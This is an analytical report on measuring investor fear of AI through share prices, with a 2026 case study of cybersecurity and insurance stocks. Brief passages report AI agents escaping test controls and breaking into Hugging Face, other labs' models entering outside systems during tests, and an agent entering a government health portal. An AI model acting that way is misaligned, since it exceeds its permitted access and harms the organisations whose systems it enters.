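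An analyst could run the same check on the software company in the invented example. If its shares had lagged the software index by at least 4% on 12 of the previous 200 trading days, or about once every 17 trading days, a lag of that size on the day of an AI announcement would be weak evidence that the announcement caused it. The placebo dates should come from a period about as turbulent as the event day, because a calm period makes any large move look rare. Dates without an AI announcement have also become hard to find. If many of the placebo dates contain real reactions to AI news, ordinary variation will look larger than it is, and the test will miss some real effects.

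Studying many events helps because unrelated news is unlikely to push prices in the same direction every time. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) averages over 29 releases of leading AI models. Shares with high exposure to AI beat those with low exposure by about 1.1% in the three days centred on a release, after adjusting for the market. The difference was about 0.3% for 36 releases from other developers. This is what we would expect if investors were responding to the more important models. It probably reflects hopes for profit more than beliefs about danger, and an average can't show whether any one release mattered. Researchers should also choose the releases before looking at prices, because a list taken from newspaper stories about market falls would include only releases that coincided with falls.

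Comparing more exposed firms with less exposed ones can help choose between explanations of a price move. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) hypothesizes that news about what AI agents can do will affect companies differently, depending on how much of their revenue-earning work agents could take over. If investors had reacted to Kimi K3 by fearing that cheap, openly available models would hurt everyone who makes them, shares in Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi should have fallen, since all three have large AI labs that publish such models. Yet they had no significant losses. The biggest losses were at labs that competed directly with the new model and had no other strong business, which suggests that investors were worried about competition.

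The same approach would be useful for security shares. They fell on February 20, 2026, when Anthropic introduced a tool for finding flaws in software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). If investors feared that the tool would replace existing products, companies that sell code scanners should have fallen furthest. If they feared a wave of AI-assisted attacks, companies that help clients recover from break-ins should have done relatively well. The analyst has to sort the companies into these groups before looking at their returns. Placebo dates are still necessary, because Cohn and colleagues were also comparing firms when they found the link on half of all trading days.

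### Rebounds

A share that falls from $100 to $60 and then rises to $90 is still 10% below where it began, but it has gained 50% from its low. Someone who wants to show that investors are alarmed about AI hacking could truthfully report the 50% gain. The same change in dollars is also a larger percentage of a lower price, so after a 40% fall a share needs to rise 67% to get back to its old price.

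Measuring from the low would exaggerate the gain even if nothing had happened, because the low can only be identified afterwards and, by definition, no later price in the period is below it. A share that moves up and down at random by a typical 2.5% a day, with no upward trend, will on average stand roughly 20% above its lowest close of the previous six months, so chance alone could explain a 20% gain "since the low".

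The correction is to report the return from before the fall as well. Starting at the exact peak exaggerates the loss, so it is better to use a date set by a rule, such as the end of the previous year or the day before the news that started the fall. If two reasonable dates give very different results, readers should see both results.

To test whether the recovery was more than a rebound, the analyst can compare it with the recovery of shares outside the security industry. These shares should have fallen by about as much over the same weeks and had a similar sensitivity to the market beforehand. The analyst should choose them without using any prices from after the fall. Suppose the group also fell from $100 to $60 but recovered only to $81. The security share, at $90, has then done 11% better than the group (90 ÷ 81). News specific to security firms can explain at most that 11%, rather than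 the 50% rise in the headline.

A figure of 11% isn't unusual if 10 of 40 comparison shares recovered by at least as much as the security share, but if only one did, there is probably something to explain. When a whole group of security firms recovers, the comparison should be with other industries that fell, because the firms in the group are not independent. Every share should be measured from before the fall, or each from its own low. Using the security shares' low for all of them would exaggerate the security shares' relative recovery, since the others may have reached their lows on different days.

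Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu recommend a more formal version of this comparison, called a synthetic control. It uses a basket of other shares, weighted to follow the share's path before the event as closely as possible. The basket's later return estimates what the share would have returned without the event. The method works well over short windows in their simulations, but it is less dependable over the long run. They also checked it against takeover contests, where the losing bidder shows roughly what would have happened to the winner without the takeover, and the results supported it only weakly.

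Rebounds last weeks or months, and event studies become less reliable as the window gets longer. Kothari and Warner trust short windows but call for great caution with windows of a year or more. If the market rises 20% during a recovery and the estimate of a share's sensitivity to the market is off by 0.3, the abnormal return will be wrong by 6 percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu add that a volatile share can fall behind a steadier index over time even if both have the same average daily return. For example, a share that rises 10% one day and falls 10% the next has lost 1%, although its average daily return is zero.

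Security shares can recover by clearly more than the comparison group even if investors' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe haven't changed. For example, the shares might have fallen because investors thought AI would replace the companies' products, then recovered when that worry faded.

### Earnings reports and the split between earnings and multiple

Earnings reports move share prices regardless of AI news. Even the large, steady companies in MacKinlay's sample had an average abnormal fall of 0.68% on the day of a bad report. Security firms tend to be smaller and faster-growing, so their share prices usually react more.

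The simplest way to exclude earnings news is to drop the days when each firm reported, including the following day if the report came after the market closed. Researchers may also need to drop days when a large competitor reported, because investors use one firm's sales to guess at another's. Alternatively, they can keep those days and estimate the effect of the reports separately, by adding a term to the fitted line for how far profits were above or below forecasts. The abnormal return is then the part of the share's return that neither the benchmark nor the earnings surprise explains.

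Leaving out the days when companies report earnings can also remove some of the evidence. If a chief executive tells analysts that customers are buying more because they fear AI-assisted attacks, the rise in the share price that follows is both earnings news and a reaction to fear of AI. It makes sense to do the calculation with and without those days, and to read what the company said if the results differ.

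For a rise that took many months, a different kind of breakdown is more useful. A share's price equals the earnings per share that analysts forecast for the next year multiplied by the forward earnings multiple. Suppose the price goes from $100 to $160 while forecast earnings go from $4.00 to $4.40. The price has risen 60% and the forecast 10%, so

change in multiple = 1.60 ÷ 1.10 = 1.45,

a rise of about 45%, from 25 times earnings to just over 36. (Subtracting 10 from 60 gives 50%, which is wrong because the two parts multiply.) Most of the rise came from investors paying more for each dollar of forecast earnings.

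That 45% rise in the multiple could come from lower interest rates and better prospects beyond the one year the forecast covers, rather than from less fear of a catastrophe. In the earlier dividend formula, with no risk of extinction and a company that pays out all its earnings, a rise in the multiple from 25 to just over 36 means that r − g, the required return minus the growth rate, fell from 4% to 2.75%. Lower interest rates could account for half a percentage point of that fall by reducing the required return, and higher expected growth could account for the other three-quarters of a point.

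The growth could come from fear of AI-assisted hacking, but it could also come from many other sources, such as a new product or a weak competitor. Analysts can also be slow to update their forecasts, in which case higher expected earnings will at first look like a higher multiple. And if a company's earnings are expected to grow 10% a year, the forecast for the next twelve months rises by 10% every year even if no analyst changes their mind.

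Lower interest rates should raise the multiples of all fast-growing companies, so comparing security firms' multiples with those of fast-growing companies in other industries helps separate out the effect of rates. The comparison doesn't show why investors expect security firms to grow faster than before.

### Reading a headline that shares moved "on AI fears"

- Check when the news became public. If the shares moved days later, look for something new on the day they moved.
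- Subtract the moves of the market and of the company's industry, and see how much is left under each.
- Find out how often the shares move that much on days without such news.
- Look for other causes on the same day, especially earnings reports, interest rates and other AI announcements.
- If the story names many companies in one industry, count them as little more than one.
- See whether the companies most exposed to the supposed fear moved the most, and in the direction the fear would predict.
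- Look at where the chart starts. If it starts at a low, find the price from before the fall and the recovery of other shares that fell as far.
- For a rise over several months, work out how much came from higher earnings forecasts before attributing any of the rest to fear.

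## Cybersecurity shares in 2026

Cybersecurity shares fell sharply three times between February and April 2026, each time after news that Anthropic's AI had become better at finding flaws in software. From the summer they rose on similar news, and by September several had doubled since January. Anyone using these shares to judge the danger from AI first has to explain why they began to rise on such news.

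The longest continuous record comes from a newsletter about the security industry. In *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, Privette (2026) followed 13 of the largest listed cybersecurity companies from January 2 to November 2 and marked the AI companies' announcements on his charts. His basket was down 25.6% at its low in April but up 64.4% by November 2, when the S&P 500 was up 10.0%. He warns that the markers show when the announcements were made and don't prove that they moved share prices.

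### Three falls, February to April

At 1 p.m. New York time on Friday, February 20, Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for flaws and suggests fixes. Cybersecurity shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). The selling continued on Monday. B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) listed falls of 12% for Tenable and Netskope and nearly 10% for CrowdStrike and Zscaler, but only 3% for Palo Alto Networks. By Tuesday, CrowdStrike had lost nearly 17%.

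Cybersecurity shares fell sharply again on Friday, March 27, after Fortune reported on a leaked draft in which Anthropic described a more powerful model called Mythos. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Zscaler each lost more than 5%, and a fund tracking the industry fell 4.5% to its lowest close since November 2023, according to VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report says Anthropic is testing a more powerful*. But the whole American market fell that day, on worries about geopolitics and consumer confidence. Privette's basket ended March down 19.8% for the year, while the S&P 500 was down 4.8%.

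Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on Tuesday, April 7. The large falls in cybersecurity shares came two days later, even though the main indices rose that day. Zscaler closed down 11.4%, CrowdStrike 7.5%, SentinelOne 5.4% and Palo Alto 3.9%, according to CRN. Other software companies did just as badly. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, lost 11.8%, and ServiceNow, which sells software for running office work, lost 7.9%. Security shares fell further on Friday morning. Privette puts the industry's loss in that sell-off at close to $30 billion.

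Adding up the three falls would exaggerate the damage, because the shares partly recovered in between. CrowdStrike traded at $368 on March 27, the day of the leak, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity Stocks Take a Hit* (2026). On April 9 it fell 7.5% to close at $394.68, so it must have closed at about $427 the day before. Even after this fall, which followed Mythos Preview, the shares were 7% above the $368 price.

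### The recovery and the autumn

By the end of June, Privette's basket had risen more than 34% from its low and was back above its January level. *Forget CrowdStrike. For 0.59% This Fund Owns It Plus 30 Cybersecurity Rivals* (Beren, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike had gained 45% for the year by June 23. No single piece of AI news accounts for this recovery. Investors were also learning about sales, because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto both have a financial quarter that ends in April and normally report on it in May or June. Brokers were revising their views too. When the shares bounced after one of the Friday sell-offs over Mythos, Webull's *Cybersecurity Stocks Rebound After Selloff, But Losses Persist Across The Sector* noted that the brokerage Wolfe Research had just upgraded CrowdStrike.

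In July, OpenAI agents got past the controls on an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Google also disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. In late August, CrowdStrike reported a 26% rise in revenue and a record increase in subscriptions. Any gain in the shares over these weeks could be a response to the break-ins, the results, or both.

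On Monday, September 14, after Amodei's essay and Altman's reply, CrowdStrike rose more than 10% during trading while the Nasdaq-100, a mostly technology index of large companies, fell more than 1%. Asianet Newsable's *Cybersecurity Stocks Jump As Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Call Sharpens Focus* also reported gains of about 8% for Okta, 7% for Palo Alto and 5% for Fortinet. Five large security companies gained between 5% and 12% from September 18 to 23, a week in which Australian officials said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal in June.

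The shares fell on Friday, September 25. Zscaler was down about 8% during trading, Palo Alto and Okta about 3%, and CrowdStrike about 1%. Asianet Newsable reported that Peter Weed, a Bernstein analyst, had cut his ratings on Palo Alto, Okta and SentinelOne. He thought demand was improving but the industry might have "gotten over its skis", meaning that investors expected too much growth. The following Monday, Palo Alto gained 4.6%. That day Nvidia announced a platform for controlling AI agents, with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto among its partners, and OpenAI said it had cancelled the release of a model because of safety concerns. By the end of September, Privette's basket was up 74.0% for the year.

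OpenAI was also trying to build its own cybersecurity business. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that it was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* described the firm as one of the best-known auditors of cryptocurrency projects. Buying an auditor would not by itself give OpenAI products that compete with CrowdStrike's.

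On October 16, security shares fell much further than the Nasdaq. By midday, Palo Alto had lost 7% and SentinelOne 9%, which *Cybersecurity Stocks Slide as AI Financing Jitters Spread* (Moadel, 2026) attributed to worries about how AI companies would pay for their expansion. On November 5, after Privette's record ends, CrowdStrike lost 9% and Okta 10% during trading. According to *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%* (Moadel, 2026), the software stocks that had risen most that year fell most that day, while the laggards barely moved. This looks more like investors taking profits than changing their views about hacking.

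Security shares rose most sharply on December 3, after the US National Security Agency and other agencies urged a rapid move to new encryption standards because confidential findings by leading AI companies might weaken the encryption now in use. The shares rose by up to 15%, according to dpa-AFX's *Aktien von Palo Alto und CrowdStrike und Co. profitieren* (2026), while the S&P 500 was down 0.7% soon after the open, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Cyberbeveiligers stijgen op Wall Street door zorgen over AI*. Palo Alto closed more than 14% higher, although AktienCheck's *Palo Alto Aktie* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet connected the warning to actual contracts and that changing the encryption would probably take years.

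### How much of the gain was recovery, and whose gain it was

A basket worth $100 on January 2 was worth $74.40 at the April low and $164.40 on November 2. The rise from the low is

164.4 ÷ 74.4 = 2.21,

or about 121%. A rise of 34% only brought the basket back to where it had started, and a further 64% took it to its November level. Both 121% and 64% are correct, but the first starts at the low. The Daily Upside's *Cybersecurity Stocks Soar Amid Mounting Concern Over AI Hacks* said that a Goldman Sachs basket of security shares had roughly doubled "since early April", which also starts close to the bottom. Even January 2 is a somewhat flattering start for CrowdStrike, whose shares had been drifting down since October 2025.

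Privette calculates that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto contributed 47.4 percentage points of the basket's gain, almost three-quarters of it. His basket starts with the same number of shares in each company, so companies with higher share prices count for more. Since those two had roughly doubled, they must have made up a little under half of the basket's value in January. The other eleven companies contributed the remaining 17 points, so as a group they gained about 30%.

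A 30% gain is still well ahead of the S&P 500, but much less spectacular. The broader First Trust Nasdaq Cybersecurity fund was up nearly 40% by October 30, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA Stocks Have Doubled This Year*, while the Nasdaq-100 was up about 11%.

### Why the same kind of news had opposite effects

News that AI hacks better can affect a security firm in two ways. Customers may spend more on protection, and AI companies may take some of that spending for themselves. Roughly,

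security firms' sales = total spending on protection × the share that existing firms keep.

Suppose a firm's share costs $100, and news of a powerful new model convinces investors that total spending will be 20% higher than they had thought. They also fear that AI companies will take 40% of the existing firms' business. If the share price follows expected sales, it drops to 1.2 × 0.6 × $100 = $72. A few months later investors decide that AI companies will take none of the business after all, and the price goes to $120. That is a rise of 67%, though nobody has changed their mind about how much hacking there will be. (These numbers are invented, but the 28% fall is close to what Privette's basket lost.)

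Many analysts thought from the start that the fear of replacement was mistaken. Madeline Brooks of Bank of America said in February that Claude Code Security checks code before a company deploys it, whereas the large security platforms monitor running computers and networks and block attacks. Barclays said the sell-off "seems incongruent". SecurityWeek pointed out that similar tools from GitHub had been available for years. When Mythos Preview came out, CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’* asked why CrowdStrike and Palo Alto would have joined Anthropic's launch programme if the model threatened their existence. It also acknowledged that investors' predictions can become self-fulfilling if enough people believe them.

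Some investors expected higher demand even before the April low. On the day of the Mythos Preview announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Hackers Using AI Give Cybersecurity Stocks a Shot at Momentum* (2026) quoted Manthan Shah of WestBridge Capital, who thought software investors were "selling first and asking questions later". Privette argues that the shares later rose because finding a flaw is the easy part, and companies still have to approve a fix, install it and check that it works. AI also produces a lot of new software, all of which needs protecting.

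The evidence for higher demand got stronger over the year. In a survey by IBM, 85% of organisations planned to raise security spending after learning what the leading AI models could do, up from 64% in 2025. CrowdStrike's chief executive called the AI boom the largest market opportunity in the company's history, and Palo Alto's chief executive said about $1 trillion of security infrastructure was already obsolete. All three companies sell security products and benefit from such claims, so CrowdStrike's reported sales are better evidence.

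However, sales grew much more slowly than share prices. CrowdStrike's revenue was up 26% on the year before, while its share price had doubled since January. Investors were therefore paying roughly 59% more for each dollar of sales (2 / 1.26 ≈ 1.59), though the periods don't match exactly. Earnings are of little use here because CrowdStrike made so little profit that its shares traded at about 6,500 times the past year's earnings in late September.

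### Do the differences between companies fit?

If investors feared in the spring that new AI tools would replace security products, shares in the companies whose products most resemble those tools should have fallen furthest. The later rise should have extended across the industry if higher demand explains it. The table's figures come from Benzinga, B2B News, CRN and Asianet Newsable, except for Tenable's gain, which comes from finanzen.at's *1 Magnificent Cybersecurity Stock That Might be a Better Value Than CrowdStrike* (2026). The September 14 figures were taken during trading.

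| Company | February 20–24 | April 9 | September 14 | Change in 2026, to the date shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | −13% | – | +8% | +141% (October 30) |
| CrowdStrike | −17% | −7.5% | +10% | +114% (October 30) |
| Fortinet | −4% (23rd only) | – | +5% | +112% (September 14) |
| Tenable | −12% (23rd only) | – | – | +106% (October 28) |
| Palo Alto | −8.6% | −3.9% | +7% | +99% (October 30) |
| Zscaler | −11% | −11.4% | – | −13% (September 18) |

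Tenable is the best test of the replacement account because its main business is finding weaknesses in companies' networks, which is close to what the AI tools do. Its shares fell more than most in February. But shares in Okta, which manages logins, and CrowdStrike, which protects individual computers, also fell heavily, even though a code scanner replaces neither. AI Investing Pulse gives a plausible reason. Most specialist code-scanning companies are private, so investors who wanted to sell shares in the threatened companies couldn't, and sold whatever security shares they owned instead. If so, we can learn little from the spring falls about which businesses investors thought AI would replace.

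Tenable's later gain of 106% is hard to reconcile with a lasting fear that AI would replace its products, since the company's business is finding security flaws and AI became extraordinarily good at finding them that same year. Okta's rise fits the demand explanation well, since companies that use AI agents have to control which systems each agent can log in to.

Zscaler, which controls the connections between a company's staff and the software they use, ought to benefit from fear of hacking as much as its rivals do. But in mid-September, when CrowdStrike's shares had doubled for the year, Zscaler's were down 13%, even though Asianet Newsable listed them among that week's biggest gainers. CRN reported in April that analysts disagreed about whether AI would help or hurt Zscaler. Perhaps investors still feared that AI would replace its products, or perhaps the company had problems unrelated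 to AI. The prices don't show which, but they do show that a general increase in hacking wasn't enough to lift every security share.

Another explanation for the differences, which has little to do with danger, is that customers have been replacing many small security products with a few broad ones from a single supplier. More than half of CrowdStrike's subscribers now use six or more of its products, and Palo Alto signed about 220 deals of this kind in its latest quarter, over twice its pace two years earlier. This shift would help both companies take business from rivals even if total spending stayed the same. But it can't fully explain the differences either, because Okta and Tenable are specialists and did at least as well as Palo Alto.

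### What remains for the announcement on two of the days

The February selling began within minutes of the announcement, which is good evidence that the announcement mattered. The size of its effect is harder to establish. Palo Alto had already cut its profit forecast when it reported results on February 17, and its shares then fell 9%, according to MarketMinute (2026). They fell just over 10% that week, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole weekly fall to Anthropic's announcement.

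CrowdStrike is a clearer case, but software shares were already falling. A fund that tracks them had lost 25% since the start of the year while the S&P 500 had barely changed, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*. In the week of the announcement, CrowdStrike fell 9.6% and four large companies that sell other kinds of business software fell between 4.6% and 10%, so CrowdStrike's fall wasn't unusual until the following Monday. If similar software shares lost 5% to 10% between Friday and Tuesday, news specific to security could account for 7 to 12 points of CrowdStrike's 17% fall. The 17% is slightly uncertain because Benzinga calls it CrowdStrike's worst four-day stretch since 2022, but there were only three trading days from the announcement to Tuesday's close.

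The September 14 rise looks clearer at first, because no large security company reported results that day and the market was falling. If a security share normally falls 1.2% when the Nasdaq-100 falls 1%, the abnormal returns were roughly 11% for CrowdStrike, 9% for Okta, 8% for Palo Alto and 6% for Fortinet. These shares had already about doubled, so the rise wasn't a rebound from a recent low. It also didn't reverse the next day, when CrowdStrike gained another 3% while technology shares fell, according to *CrowdStrike Advances 3%* (Moadel, 2026).

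Other explanations are still possible. Investors were moving money out of chipmakers that week, and some of it went into security shares. Nvidia's chief executive had said the week before that cybersecurity would probably be the next major use of AI, and brokers were still reacting to CrowdStrike's strong results. The four companies' shares also moved together, so they count as little more than one observation. Within eight weeks, large security shares fell by between 7% and 10% on several days, which commentators attributed to high valuations, AI companies' financing and a change of mood after the midterm elections. A 10% move was therefore large, but not so rare that only a warning about AI could have caused it.

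The warnings probably caused much of the September 14 rise. Amodei's essay listed cyberattacks among several risks, including bioterrorism and loss of control over AI, and investors bought shares in companies that sell protection against cyberattacks. This judgement is based on news reports, brokers' notes and a newsletter. None of these sources includes an abnormal-return calculation or a check of placebo dates, and no peer-reviewed event study supports any of these attributions.

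### What the gain in value says about spending

In Marginal Revolution, Cowen cited an estimate of $100 billion a year in extra cyber costs worldwide. That figure can be compared with the rise in share prices only indirectly, because it is an annual cost, while a company's market value is what investors would pay today for all its future profits.

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto were each worth very roughly $120 billion at the start of 2026. Gains of 114% and 99% would have added about $250 billion in total by the end of October. If a security company keeps 20% of its sales as profit and investors pay 25 times profit for its shares, each extra dollar of yearly sales adds $5 of market value. The $250 billion then corresponds to about $50 billion a year in extra sales. If investors pay 50 times profit because they expect fast growth, $25 billion is enough. Based on their latest quarters, the two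 companies' combined sales were around $20 billion a year.

The rise in these two shares would take up between a quarter and a half of the $100 billion. That's a lot for two companies, particularly as the estimate includes money that victims lose to hackers or spend on lawyers, which doesn't go to CrowdStrike. Either investors expected costs to rise by more than the estimate, or they expected these companies to take business from rivals, or they had become too optimistic, as Weed suspected. But even a cost increase of $200 billion a year would be less than 0.2% of world output, so investors could justify these share prices without expecting a catastrophe.

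Share prices are decent evidence that investors expect companies to spend much more on security, and that investors no longer expect AI companies to take most of that business. They don't give a probability of catastrophe, because it isn't clear whether security shares would rise or fall in one. Customers might sue a security company that failed to protect them, for example. CrowdStrike still has legal costs from its flawed update of July 2024, which was an accident and did far less damage than the attacks people fear from AI.

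The formula for turning a price change into a change in probability gives absurd results here. If a catastrophe would make security shares more valuable, the falls of February and April imply that investors thought a catastrophe had become less likely just after Anthropic demonstrated an AI that was better at hacking. If a catastrophe would make the shares less valuable, the rise on September 14 implies that investors thought it had become less likely while the heads of two leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace because of the dangers.

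## Insurers' shares and the price of insurance

Security shares could rise or fall in a catastrophe, but insurers' shares are more likely to fall, because insurers lose money when their customers suffer damage. Insurers also employ people to estimate the chance and cost of rare losses, and they lose money if those estimates are badly wrong. They might therefore notice early if AI were about to cause enormous damage, and their share prices might fall. But the fall could be small, because insurers take great care to avoid paying for enormous damage, and the law protects their shareholders from the losses they fail to avoid.

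### How much of a disaster reaches the shareholders

Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of capital, meaning its assets exceed what it expects to owe by that amount. If AI-assisted hackers cause $15 billion of unexpected claims, the insurer fails. Its shareholders lose $10 billion and its customers go unpaid for the other $5 billion. If the unexpected claims are $1,000 billion, the customers go unpaid for $990 billion, but the shareholders still lose $10 billion, because the legal rule of limited liability prevents them from losing more than their shares are worth.

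The table adds an ordinary bad year, in which unexpected claims are $5 billion, and gives each event an invented probability.

| Unexpected claims | Chance | Expected claims | Expected loss to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 10% | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $15 billion | 1% | $0.15 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $1,000 billion | 1% | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |

The risk of an ordinary bad year should lower the share price five times as much as the risk of the largest disaster, though the disaster's expected cost is twenty times as high. If investors decided that the 1% danger would cost $1,000 billion rather than $15 billion, the share price wouldn't change. In principle, the analyst could still use the price to estimate the chance that claims exceed $10 billion, and wouldn't have to guess what the shares would be worth afterwards, because they would be worth nothing.

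But much of the damage costs insurers nothing. A policy with a limit of $5 million pays $5 million whether an attack costs the customer $6 million or $600 million. Many victims have no policy, because few companies buy cyber insurance, according to a report by the rating agency AM Best summarised in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. At the end of 2025 Beazley, a specialist in cyber insurance, had $670 million in catastrophe bonds and more than $1 billion of cover for large cyber losses, Artemis reported. The government might pay for some of the rest. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American government agreed to share insurers' losses from major terrorism, and investors may expect similar help after an AI disaster.

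Insurers can also change their prices every year. *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos*, by the cyber-loss modelling firm CyberCube, describes the insurer's worry as how wrong it could be over a 12-month policy. Suppose hacking permanently adds $30 million a year to the claims an insurer pays. The insurer loses $30 million in the first year, then raises its annual premiums by $30 million and loses nothing more. If the same hacking adds $30 million a year to a security firm's profit, and investors pay 25 times profit, the firm's market value rises by $750 million. Security firms' shares should therefore react much more strongly than insurers' shares, even if both sets of shareholders have the same beliefs about hacking.

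### Fear of claims and fear for brokers

Beazley was the natural choice for an investor who wanted to track cyber claims through a share price, but Zurich, a much larger general insurer, completed its purchase of the company in 2026. Beazley's price would also have been a poor guide for part of that year before the purchase closed, because the shares of a company being taken over mostly follow the buyer's offer. AM Best expects Zurich to provide Beazley's subsidiaries with significant reinsurance from 2027.

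Cyber isn't yet a significant part of the overall risk for many insurers and reinsurers, according to Brittany Baker of CyberCube in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026). Their profits depend far more on storms and lawsuits. The quiet 2026 hurricane season would have helped their shares whatever investors thought about AI.

AI can also threaten insurance companies without causing any damage, because it might do brokers' work for less. Brokers find policies for customers and earn commission on the premiums. News reports often group brokers and insurers together as "insurance stocks", which hides the difference between a fear of more claims and a fear that AI will replace brokers. If investors expect more claims, insurers' shares should fall, while brokers' shares should stay steady or rise, because premiums and commissions would go up and brokers don't pay claims.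 If investors expect AI to replace brokers, brokers' shares should fall and insurers' shares should do relatively well, because insurers would save on commission. When both fall on the day of an AI announcement, a fall in the whole market is a more likely cause than either fear.

Insurers' shares could fall because investors expect more hacking or because insurers are competing too hard on price. Premiums also help distinguish these causes, since they should soon rise in the first case but would already be falling in the second.

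A good event study would therefore compare insurers that sell a lot of cyber cover with insurers that sell little, treat brokers separately, and use placebo dates from outside the hurricane season. Even then, it would measure fear of next year's claims better than fear of a catastrophe, because limited liability caps shareholders' losses. The evidence below comes from policy wording, premiums and bonds, not share returns, so it can't isolate what insurers' shareholders believe about a catastrophe.

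### What the exclusions for AI mean

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office introduced its exclusion for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. It applies to general liability policies, which pay when a business harms somebody else. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to use it. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that other policies may still cover losses involving AI. For example, a cyber or property policy might pay if an AI failure at a logistics company disrupts its customers' supplies.

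By July, insurers were filing more requests with regulators to exclude AI from coverage, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Nobody would know how widely insurers used the exclusions until customers renewed their policies.

An insurer that is confident a risk is high can usually charge more to cover it, as car insurers do with young drivers. Exclusions make more sense when the insurer doesn't know how high the risk is, so AI exclusions don't necessarily mean that insurers have found AI too dangerous to insure.

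Suppose a customer wants $1 million of cover and the insurer thinks the chance of a claim is somewhere between 0.5% and 8%. If it sets the price for a 2% chance and the true chance is 8%, it will lose money across all such policies, because it underpriced every one. To be safe, it asks for $80,000. The customer thinks the chance is 1%, which makes the cover worth about $10,000 to her on average, so she refuses. The insurer might as well exclude the risk, even though its best guess of the chance of a claim could be quite low. Hindustan Times gave much the same explanation, that threats from AI are so new and poorly understood that neither buyers nor sellers know what the cover is worth. A few tiny startups do sell AI insurance.

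Some of this is also routine. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), the filing with the AI exclusion also included new wording on assault and battery, human trafficking, punitive damages and war. Few people would infer from the assault wording that insurers expect more assaults. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for a way to deal with an emerging risk, and that Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, wrote the exclusions in response.

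Hacking went through a similar process. Older policies didn't mention it, so insurers sometimes had to cover losses they had never charged for, which the industry called "silent cyber". They began to exclude hacking, and then sold separate cyber policies. Fenwick thinks AI may be following the same path. If so, AI risk could eventually have its own price, which would be much more useful than an exclusion for estimating the danger.

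Unknown risk and ordinary caution are enough to explain the exclusions. Their wording mostly concerns lawsuits a business might face for using a chatbot or an image generator, so it is very weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

Losses that insurers exclude fall on someone else, possibly the companies that build AI. Financial Express' *AI cyber risks ‘went up 10-fold’ after Anthropic’s Mythos, JPMorgan CEO says* reported that Anthropic warned in its share sale prospectus of legal claims over the actions of rogue AI agents. Anthropic also warned that the liability limits in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate". But Anthropic's shareholders have limited liability, as insurers' shareholders do, so its share price would also fail to reflect very large losses.

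### Falling cyber premiums

On October 6, 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on Bloomberg TV that risks from AI "went up 10-fold after Mythos", according to The Business Times' *‘Legitimate concern’* (2026). The same day, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) pointed out that cyber insurance was still getting cheaper. The figure was Dimon's own estimate, offered without evidence, as Xataka's *Los riesgos de ciberseguridad en la era de la IA* noted. Still, a falling price is surprising if the risk rose by even 50%.

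The insurance broker Marsh publishes an index of what businesses pay to renew their policies. The table shows how much worldwide prices in the index changed from a year earlier, so the quarterly changes shouldn't be added together. The figures for late 2025 come from Cash.Online's *Prämienrückgang in der Industrieversicherung setzt sich fort*, those for the first half of 2026 from *Ceny ubezpieczeń na świecie spadły o 6% w drugim kwartale 2026 roku* (a Polish report on the index), and the latest from ECO's *Preços dos seguros comerciais no mundo caem 5% no terceiro trimestre* (2026).

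| Quarter | All business insurance | Financial and professional | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | −4% | −4% | −7% |
| January–March 2026 | −5% | −5% | −5% |
| April–June 2026 | −6% | −3% | −5% |
| July–September 2026 | −5% | −3% | −4% |

Plentiful capital is the best-supported explanation for the fall. Business insurance as a whole had become cheaper for nine quarters in a row (Hemenway, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, 2026). The price of property insurance, which has little to do with hacking, fell by 10% in the latest quarter, much more than the price of cyber insurance. Marsh attributed the general decline to abundant capital, cheaper reinsurance and strong competition. The French reinsurer SCOR found that American reinsurance prices, adjusted for risk, were 15% to 20% lower in June and July than a year before (Moneycab, *Markt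 für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu*, 2026).

There are small signs that insurers became warier of cyber risk. At the end of 2025, cyber prices were falling 3 percentage points faster than the average, but by the third quarter of 2026 they were falling 1 point more slowly. Compared with financial and professional insurance prices, they went from falling 3 points faster to falling 1 point faster. In September, *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported that US loss ratios were rising and that prices might be near their floor. A loss ratio is claims divided by premiums, so it also rises when premiums fall. If claims stay at $60 and the premium drops from $100 to $96, the ratio rises from 60% to 62.5% with no increase in hacking.

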